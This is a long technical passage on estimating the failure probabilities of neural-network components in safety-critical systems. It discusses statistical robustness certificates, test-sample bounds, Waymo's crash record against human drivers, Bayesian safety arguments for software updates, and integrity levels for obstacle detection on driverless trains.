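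Structural engineers would call this number of standard deviations a reliability index, β. The threshold corresponds to a structure's strength, and the wrong-class score corresponds to the load effect. Both are on the same scale, so the network's margin can be measured, at least for images close to those it already recognises. A limit of one in a billion corresponds to a β of 6.0, compared with 5.2 over one year for the highest consequence class in the first Eurocodes.

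The threshold leaves some errors uncounted, however. Levy and Katz count a misclassification only if the wrong class scores above the threshold, because they reason that a system should warn its operator when its confidence is low. But the scores of all classes add up to 1, so any copy with a wrong-class score above 0.5 is misclassified. In the first example, where that score averages 0.499, nearly half of the copies are misclassified, yet the method gives the image a robustness score of about 96%. A pilot might respond to a low-confidence warning, but an emergency brake has about a second to act, and a car whose network gives a pedestrian's image a score of 0.55 for "empty road" may well not brake at all. For this use, the threshold would have to be the "empty road" score above which the car does not brake.

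### A budget for glare, scratches and noise

Levy and Perl divide the permitted failure probability among the conditions that could disturb the camera, much as aviation engineers divide an objective among the parts of an aircraft. If ω is the share of driving in which a condition occurs, the shares must satisfy

Σ ω · P(failure in that condition) ≤ 1 in a billion per hour

Their three conditions are glare from the sun or headlights, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. Glare is common but brief. Scratches are rarer but more likely to cause a failure. Noise is always present. They do not assign numbers to these conditions, so the figures below are invented.

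| Condition | Share of driving hours | Permitted failures per billion hours in that condition | Contribution per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 8 | 0.4 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

A developer whose camera fails the test can use such a budget to see which condition to work on. But the budget is accurate only if it uses the right share of driving hours for each condition. In a region where glare occurs in 20% of driving hours, glare alone would contribute 1.6 failures per billion hours, and the same camera would exceed the limit.

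Conditions can also make each other worse. A scratch scatters sunlight across the image, so a scratched lens in low sun may be far worse than either problem alone. If the two occur independently, they coincide in one driving hour out of 2,000. One failure per 100,000 of those hours would add 5 failures per billion driving hours, five times the whole budget. The developer can add the combination as a fourth condition, but has to think of it first. None of the three conditions would have covered the woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe, because the system kept changing its classification of her for reasons unrelated to glare, scratches or noise.

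The braking example is a proof of concept. Levy and Perl describe what a tester would do but report no images, scores or failure rate for any braking camera. They say full validation would require a real deployed system, an independently established limit, and repeated tests over several software updates. The example shows how the parts of the procedure fit together, but not whether any network could pass.

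### Reading a tail at six standard deviations

The evidence for the test's accuracy comes from much smaller networks. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared it with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the possible inputs into ever smaller regions until each is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Exact Count gives the true failure probability, but the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network. The comparison used networks of about 300 neurons for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that is a standard subject for formal proof. The statistical estimates were within 1% of the exact ones and took minutes instead of hours. Where Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours, the statistical test took less than 16 minutes.

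A robustness estimate accurate to within 1% is good enough to compare two networks or find a weak class, but it is far too coarse for a limit of one in a billion. Robustness scores of 99.9999999% and 99% differ by only about 1%, yet the second allows ten million times as many failures.

A test with 10,000 altered copies also provides almost no information about scores six standard deviations from the average, because the most extreme of 10,000 normally distributed scores usually lies a little under four standard deviations out. Beyond that, the estimated failure probability depends on the assumed curve. With a normal curve, a threshold at six standard deviations gives a failure probability of about 1 in a billion. If the true spread is 5% larger than the estimate, the probability is nearly 6 times as high, and if 10% larger, about 25 times. An error of 10% is quite possible with 200 copies,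 since it is only twice the standard error of the estimated spread.

More copies reduce this error but do not show that the curve has the right shape. Levy and Katz accept a distribution as normal if it passes the Anderson-Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails. Only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images passed without the power transformation. Passing shows that the observed scores fit a normal curve, but it provides little evidence about the region where there are no scores. Suppose one altered copy in 10,000 falls into a narrow region where the network fails completely. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of missing that region. The scores could then look normal and give a calculated failure probability of one in a billion, while the true probability is 100,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss such a weakness and that the network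 would then receive a false certificate.

Partial factors for beams also depend on an assumed tail, but an engineer who doubts that assumption can add a margin of safety by using more material, about 12% more in the earlier timber example. The calculated failure probability for a beam is also only notional, whereas Levy and Perl's certificate gives a literal failure probability for a product with no track record.

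When the scores are not normal even after the transformation, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the certified conditions until they are, or testing every possible input where feasible. In one such case they describe, a language model tested on sentences with random typing errors, the scores failed the normality check, but the method's estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% were close to the true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. The normality assumption matters little when failures are as common as 1 in 20, because the sample contains plenty of them. Narrowing the conditions is a doubtful remedy for a braking camera, because it excludes the kinds of glare or noise in which the network behaves irregularly, and the car will still encounter them.

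### Billions of images or billions of billions

The allowance for the chance selection of images comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai used for the sign detector. Here only an underestimate of the failure probability matters, so the one-sided form is enough:

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2t²)

where n is the number of images, t is the allowance added to the measured average, and α is the accepted probability that the true average is higher still. Even if the measured average is zero, t must not exceed one in a billion. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is 4.6. The formula then requires 4.6/(2 · 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer that processed a million images per second would need about 73,000 years, without counting the altered copies of each image. Levy and Perl point out that developers can calculate n in advance for exactly this limit and confidence, but they do not give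 the result.

A simpler test needs far fewer images. The tester draws each image at random from the conditions of use, records only whether the network is right, and accepts the network if it makes no mistake at all. A network with failure probability p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives

n ≈ ln(1/α) / p

or about 4.6 × 10⁹ images. The table shows the lowest upper bound that each method can give at 99% confidence if the tester finds no failures.

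| Number of independent images | Bound from Hoeffding's inequality | Bound from failure-free testing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 4.6 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 0.15% | 4.6 in a million |
| 4.6 billion | 2.2 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in a billion | 2 in 10¹⁸ |

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many images because it does not take into account that failures are rare. Levy and Perl concede that it is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon networks that are safe enough. No network, however good, could meet a one-in-a-billion target with any realistic number of images.

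A computer processing 1,000 images per second could complete a failure-free test of 4.6 billion images in 53 days. The difficulty is obtaining 4.6 billion independent pictures of pedestrians with reliable labels. Altered copies of the same photograph do not count as independent, because a network that recognises one will probably recognise the rest.

Fitting a normal curve turns a few thousand scores into a probability of one in a billion, but this avoids the problem only if the tail of the curve is accurate. Hoeffding's inequality covers only the chance selection of images. It assumes that the probability calculated for each image is correct, so the certificate makes no allowance for error in the tail.

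### Errors before any disturbance

The test uses only images that the network already classifies correctly. Suppose a network misses 1% of pedestrians in clear images but is completely stable on the rest. Its certificate would show a failure probability near zero, although its miss rate is ten million times the limit. To include these errors, a tester has to add the network's ordinary error rate on unaltered images to the result. For most image classifiers, that rate would be much larger than anything the certificate measures.

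A developer who works only towards the certificate could make the car less safe. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to detect traffic signs, once in the normal way and once with images altered to mislead the network. Training with altered images usually makes a network more stable, but it reduced this detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. They found that the loss of accuracy could outweigh the gain in stability and make the robot less reliable overall.

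There is also a mismatch of units. The limit is a rate per hour, whereas the test gives a probability per altered image. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the conversion for a system that processes K inputs per hour over t hours:

p = −ln(1 − P) / (K · t)

where P is the permitted failure probability for the whole period and p the permitted probability per input. A camera that supplies 10 images per second produces 36,000 in an hour. One failure in a billion hours then allows a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image, and the threshold has to be about 7.5 standard deviations from the average instead of 6. A network that just met one in a billion per image would fail about once in 28,000 hours.

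This conversion assumes that every image is an independent opportunity for failure and that a single wrong image causes one. Neither is true of a braking camera. Most images contain no pedestrian in the car's path, and braking can usually wait until the next image if one is wrong. A long run of wrong images, like the changing labels in Tempe, is much more dangerous. To convert a failure rate per image into one per hour, the developer needs to know how often a car encounters pedestrians and how often the network misses one in a whole series of images. Levy and Perl's budget omits this step, which the analysis of the sign detector included.

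### Weighting each kind of input by its frequency

Dong and colleagues had earlier proposed a method that counts ordinary errors as well as unstable ones. They define the probability of misclassification as

λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

This is the continuous version of the sum that Pai used for the sign detector: I(x) is 1 for a misclassified input and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the operational profile. It also has the same form as the failure probability of a structure,

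P = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x for which g(x) < 0

where x contains the strengths and loads, f is their joint probability density, and g is the margin. In both cases the failure probability is the share of what occurs in reality that falls on the wrong side of a boundary. For a beam, the boundary is a smooth curve that engineers can write down, and most failures lie near one design point. A network's errors may be scattered over many small regions that nobody has located.

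Dong and colleagues therefore divide the possible inputs into small cells and add up the results:

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. They demonstrate the method on a problem set by Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square and belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they divide the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004, small enough that each should contain only one true class. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell from the density of the collected points, then test the network on random points within the cell. They cautiously count any cell that turns out to contain both classes as a complete failure.

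| Data | Error on test data | Estimate with equal weights | Estimate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial set with sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial set with dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

For the Siemens problem, weighting cells by use raises the estimate by almost two thirds, because the network makes most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where many inputs occur. Weighting all cells equally would therefore underestimate the failures in service.

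The weighted estimates are all lower than the error on the test data, although both should measure the same thing if the data represent actual use. The estimate is about a tenth of the test error for the sparse data, a quarter for the Siemens problem, and two thirds for the dense data. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the stability of these networks. Their treatment of cells with no collected points is probably another reason. No true label is available in these cells, so the method uses the class that the network predicts most often there. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts its predictions as correct. Sparser data leave more cells empty, so more errors can go unnoticed. For the Siemens problem, the 97.5% upper bound is only 0.2% above the estimate and does not account for this source of error.

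The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Two inputs with 250 steps each give 62,500 cells, while ten give about 10²⁴. In another example from Dong and colleagues, an underwater robot inspects pipes and cables, and each of its images consists of 196,608 numbers. They therefore use a second network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimate the frequencies in this smaller space. They then test the neighbourhoods of a random selection of the collected images and calculate a weighted average. This makes the computation feasible, but the result covers only the neighbourhoods of images already collected. It also depends on whether the eight numbers preserve the details that cause errors. The compression could well remove a faint scratch across a pedestrian's outline, for example.

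Multilevel splitting, which Dong and colleagues use to find rare failures near an image, would improve the braking certificate. It approaches the failure region in steps. At each step, the tester keeps the tenth of the altered copies of the image that come closest to failure and generates new copies around them. Nine steps, each with a probability of one tenth, reach a probability of one in a billion with thousands of copies instead of billions. Structural engineers use similar simulations. The tester observes the tail directly and doesn't have to assume a normal curve, but the steps can still miss a failure region if the scores around it don't indicate that failure is near. The method estimates the probability of failure near one image, so the tester still needs a representative set of images to start from.

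### Test times from 1993

The limits of testing were clear long before regulators had to consider neural networks. In 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to test aircraft control software. If the permitted failure probability is one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours. One copy of the system would take 1.14 million years to run for that long, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. A million cars driving continuously would take about fourteen months, but the system would have to be installed in all of them before the test could begin.

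Finding and correcting errors during the test does not shorten it enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the error record of an experimental program and estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target at 10 inputs per second. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that remain after long testing rarely cause errors.

They also examined redundancy. Suppose three programs vote, and each gives a wrong answer to one input in a million. If their errors are independent, two or more are wrong together for about 3 inputs in 10¹². At one input per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. If the errors are not independent, the failure probability could be as high as 1% per hour. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much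 more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Two pedestrian detectors trained by different teams would probably both have trouble detecting the same dark figure in heavy rain.

Littlewood and Strigini approach the testing problem by asking how much confidence a failure-free test can justify. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

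R(t) = t₀ / (t + t₀)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. Only strong earlier evidence can shorten the test. Engineers have such evidence for a new beam from generations of similar beams, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

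They also explain why safety margins work better for mechanical parts than for software. An engineer can design a part for more stress than it will meet and expect it to be very reliable under normal stress. This reasoning requires a known stress factor and a system that responds to it smoothly. Software often has neither, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under excessive load. The braking camera is a partial exception. Glare and noise have measurable strengths, and a regulator could require the network to withstand 1.5 times their normal levels, similar to a load factor for snow. That would provide a margin against them, but not against a pedestrian whose shape the network has never learned.

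Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the limit to what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and denied that they had set a fixed number. Faster computers had made much larger simulated tests possible. With such tests, they argued, the doubt shifts to whether the test equipment is sound and can reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

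Changing the measure can also make a target feasible to test. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper recommends using the probability of failure on demand for systems that act only when something else has gone wrong, as an emergency brake does. If a car needs its emergency brake once in 1,000 hours, one missed emergency in a billion hours corresponds to one miss in a million emergencies. About 4.6 million independent emergencies without a miss would demonstrate this rate with 99% confidence, and a simulator could run that many. The developer would still have to show that the simulated emergencies resemble real ones in kind and frequency, and would need a separate limit for false alarms, which can occur at any time during driving.

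## Driverless cars and the evidence of miles driven

In 2013, traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. At an average of 25 mph, that is about 270 deaths per billion hours. A driverless car that only has to match human drivers therefore has a far easier target than one failure in a billion hours, and a large fleet can collect relevant evidence on the road. Every crash counts whatever its cause, so nobody has to list the failure modes first. The comparison also covers the whole system, including the car's learned components, ordinary software and brakes, and any staff who advise it remotely.

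### The miles required in 2016

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. At the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, the formula for failure-free testing gives ln(20)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death, for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, had cited only 1.4 million miles of road tests to the US Congress.

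It takes many more miles to show that the cars are slightly better than people. If they cause 20% fewer deaths, the required distance rises to about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the driverless cars about 43. In a smaller sample, chance could easily produce a 20% difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went into general use. But a large improvement takes far fewer miles to detect than a small one, and non-fatal crashes provide evidence much sooner than deaths.

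### What 271 million miles show

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes its crash and mileage data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock required. The table compares the cars' crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance, calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

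| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Chance cannot explain these differences. Three serious crashes is a small number, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes, is 85% below the human figure.

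The human figures come from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Because dense districts have more crashes, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury figure upward for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but does not adjust the figures for the other two outcomes.

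Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous.

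Waymo made this comparison itself, although it uses public crash reports and publishes its data for others to check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) covering 2021 to 2024. At that time the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, required companies to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers do not report such incidents. The researchers therefore read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, disregarding damage to the car's expensive sensors.

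Of Waymo's driverless crashes, 64 met this standard, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. Judging which crashes meet the standard is subjective, but if Waymo's true rate were the same as the human rate, the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude more than two crashes for every one they counted.

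Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies greatly between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. In Waymo's own comparison, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%. The two studies cover different years and outcomes, but the choice of human drivers for comparison probably matters as well. IIHS used whole urban areas and gave no extra weight to busy districts. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Without the correction for unreported crashes it would be about 4.6, still higher than the average rate for crashes of every kind in the IIHS study.

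Both studies compare Waymo with the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody can calculate their crash rate without knowing how many miles they drive, and nobody knows that. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which includes a comparison with newer cars. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent models, so better vehicles account for little of the difference.

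The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) raises another objection, that driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people inside to injure. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployment are down by as much as injury crashes. This supports the overall result, although empty cars may still account for a small part of the reduction in injuries.

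### Deaths, and minor crashes as a substitute

At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistical test of deaths alone, and reports them only as part of the broader categories. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* mentions one death in the reports to NHTSA for June 2025 to May 2026, that of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled.

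One death raises the distance required for 95% confidence from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Waymo says its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they could reach that total in spring 2027 if nobody else dies. The national death rate would still be a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads. It also spreads each death over the miles of all the vehicles in a crash, which makes it a stricter standard for a single fleet than it appears.

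In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, which would require only about 1 million miles of driving. He argued that seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and that driverless cars will still have them. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars must then encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

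Bishop's proposal also assumes that a similar share of crashes is severe whoever is driving, but Waymo's record suggests otherwise. About 1.6% of its injury crashes caused a serious injury or a death, compared with 5.7% for human drivers, so an estimate based on minor crashes would have understated its advantage in severe ones. The difference is probably due to the mix of crashes. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

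A learned component could produce the opposite pattern if it failed rarely but at full speed, as in Tempe. Suppose a software fault kills one person every 100 million miles and causes no other crashes. It would add about as many deaths as human drivers cause, but only one injury crash to the 67 that Waymo's cars have over that distance. An analyst who counted injuries would not notice it. Cruise, another robotaxi company, ended its programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A low rate of minor crashes does little to rule out such an event, because the danger lay in what the car did after the first impact.

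### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything known about a car before it drives on public roads, including the company's reasons for thinking it safe. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. It starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the results of driving. But nobody can justify a complete prior distribution, and when deaths are very rare, its details largely determine the answer.

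*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one belief, for example 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Many prior distributions fit this belief, and the method uses the one that least supports the claim under test.

Suppose the claim is that the car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Let p be the human rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, let ε be the engineering goal, 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and let θ be the prior confidence of 90% that the car meets this goal. In the least favourable distribution, the car has a 90% probability of just meeting the goal and a 10% probability of being barely worse than human drivers. A much worse car would probably have killed someone early in the test, so a car that fails the claim by a hair is the hardest to rule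 out. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

After 69 million miles, the good car has a 99% chance of a record without deaths and the bad one a 47% chance. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.89, for the good car and 0.1 × 0.47, or 0.047, for the bad one. The good car's share of the total is 95%. To a close approximation, the distance required is

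n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The required distance depends mostly on the assessor's prior confidence. With a prior of 90%, 69 million miles only reduce the doubt from 10% to 5%. An assessor who begins with even odds needs about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated, and one who begins at 95% needs none. The safety goal matters much less, since lowering it from 100 times the safety of human drivers to ten times only raises the distance from 69 to 76 million miles.

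Much of the proof must therefore come from engineering evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car without using machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The assessor would ask how many similar systems, verified with similar care, later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Some such history exists for conventional software, but it is short for subsystems that supervise a learned driver. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message sent to a mailing list in December 2025, one of the method's developers concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the prior confidence.

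No amount of driving can justify claiming a rate below the engineering goal, because the assessor has offered no reason to believe the rate is that low. The least favourable prior for confidence in a limit differs from the one for the expected number of deaths, and an assessor who uses one in place of the other will get an answer that is too optimistic.

The formula above treats each mile as an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may depend on one another. It also points out that assessors can estimate the probability that some industrial protection software has no faults, whereas nobody can expect driving software that relies on machine learning to be free of faults.

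In the example with 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million to about 1.56 billion miles, according to the formula that Zhao and colleagues give for this case. After a death, the least favourable prior is the one in which a good car has the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. A death would be extremely unlikely with such a car, so it is strong evidence that the car is bad. If the assessor could rule out rates below 10⁻¹¹, the distance would fall to about 710 million miles.

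The death of the motorcyclist shows why this lower limit matters. A driverless car cannot stop other people from running into it, so a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ is impossible if it covers every death involving the car. That rate might make sense for deaths the car causes, but the assessor would then have to decide who caused each one. If an assessor with 90% prior confidence leaves out this death and assumes no others, Waymo has driven about four times the miles needed, but if the assessor includes it, Waymo has driven less than a fifth of them. When the operating record leaves doubt about how to classify a death, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence for each possible classification and using the lowest.

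### Software updates

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions. The company defends combining them by noting that research on automatic emergency braking often pools systems from several manufacturers to measure the technology's benefit. It also says it approves each new version separately, through a safety case and internal tests.

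Pooled miles show how the service has affected road safety so far, but not whether the latest version is as good as the earlier ones. The long-term record is encouraging. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes at 7.1 million miles, close to the 82% that Waymo reports today. But Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week and have about three injury crashes in that time. If an update doubled that rate, the company would probably need several weeks of crash data to be sure of the increase, and the average over all versions would hardly change.

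Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an old version's driving record can count as evidence for a new one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death for 95% confidence | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
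| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 80% | 170 million | 10 months |

If the company updates its software more often than every five weeks, each new version will be replaced before it completes even the shorter of these tests. The old version's record cannot remove the remaining doubt because, under the least favourable prior, the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous. More miles with the old version make this combination more credible, so they can even increase the distance required.

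At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the 69 million the old one needed. An assessor might therefore prefer to discard the old record and start again, but that would help only if separate evidence gave 90% confidence that the new version meets the original goal. This is a much stronger claim than saying the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a steady decline in how often a human test driver has to take control, which companies might also cite, is not evidence of safety. Drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes fail to notice dangerous situations, and they become less attentive as the software improves. A trend over many updates is also weak evidence about the latest one, which may have made the car worse without yet causing a crash.

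A developer that finds a dangerous fault should correct it, even though the correction partly invalidates its statistics. Zhao and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If an unchanged safety subsystem prevents most accidents, the failure rate of the whole car may stay nearly constant while the learned components change. The developer must then show that the subsystem also handles the updated software's mistakes, which may differ from those it handled before.

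### New cities and new roads

The same calculation applies when a car moves to another city, since the operational profile changes even if the software does not. In Atlanta, Waymo has driven enough miles to show a reduction in some types of crash, but not yet in the most serious ones. Over the first 5.4 million miles, the company found statistically significant reductions of 94% in crashes with airbag deployment and 86% in injury crashes, compared with human drivers. Waymo had no crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 on average and none about 30% of the time. It would take nearly 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is below the Atlanta human benchmark of 0.22 per million miles.

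Adding cities does not test the cars in conditions that none of those cities has. Waymo says that its present cities get no appreciable snow, so its record is no evidence of how well its cars drive in snow. The crash comparisons also leave out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes occur. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to improve how its cars deal with construction sites. The NHTSA reports showed no crashes at such sites in Phoenix, so the company must have based the pause on other evidence.

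### Human drivers as the standard

Human crash rates serve as the benchmark for driverless cars, as the reliability of existing buildings does for structural codes, but a safety record transfers more easily between buildings than between driving systems. A new steel beam obeys the same mechanics as an old one, and an engineer can calculate how much a longer span or a heavier load changes its safety margin. Another company's driving software may share little with Waymo's beyond its purpose, so Waymo's miles are weak evidence that it is safe. Building designs also change slowly, whereas a mistake in a software update can reach every car in a fleet.

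A U.S. regulator could not yet apply the comparison to every company, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. IIHS wants a better national system and warns that reading crash descriptions one by one will not work for larger fleets. Waymo treats the crash record as a later check on its safety case and does not use the comparison to decide whether a new version is safe enough.

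There is a serious argument for accepting cars that are only slightly safer than the average driver. Waymo cites a RAND model in which introducing such cars early prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Crash statistics alone cannot show that a car meets this standard, because nobody records how many miles careful and competent people drive.

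Other industries compare a new system with an older one instead of with a person. Zhao and colleagues mention medical devices, which can qualify as "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, and European railways, where the phrase is "globally at least equivalent". In both cases, the older system has its own record, and the assessor can examine how the new one differs from it.

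## Obstacle detection on driverless trains

Driverless metros have run for decades, in Paris since 1998, on closed tracks where little can get in the way. A driverless freight train on an ordinary line has to detect a fallen tree, a person on the track or a car stuck on a level crossing. No such train on Europe's main lines has a driving record like Waymo's, so engineers have to argue for its safety by calculation. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) make such a calculation for a detector with six camera channels. They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, and calculate that all six would miss the same obstacle about three times in 10 billion hours. This rate is far below the limit they apply, but it depends almost entirely on the channels missing different obstacles.

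### Tolerable rates and integrity levels

IEC 61508, the basic standard for industrial safety systems, gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The level determines how often the function may fail dangerously and how rigorously its developers must work. The failure limit is a probability per demand for functions that seldom act, such as an emergency shutdown, and a rate per hour for those that act often or continuously.

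| Level | Highest probability of failure per demand | Highest rate of dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

For each hazard, railway engineers set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency at which it may occur. The obstacle detector's hazard is reporting a clear track when something is on it. Gleirscher and colleagues adopt a tolerable rate of 1 in 10 million per hour, the limit for SIL 3, because a freight train that hits an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train does. The European railway standards did not yet cover trains without drivers, so this figure comes from research projects. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a longer report by Peleska, Brüning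 and colleagues (2023), exempts trains with dangerous goods, which would keep a driver on board. The report is not quite consistent about the level, since its overview of the train's components puts the obstacle detector at SIL 4.

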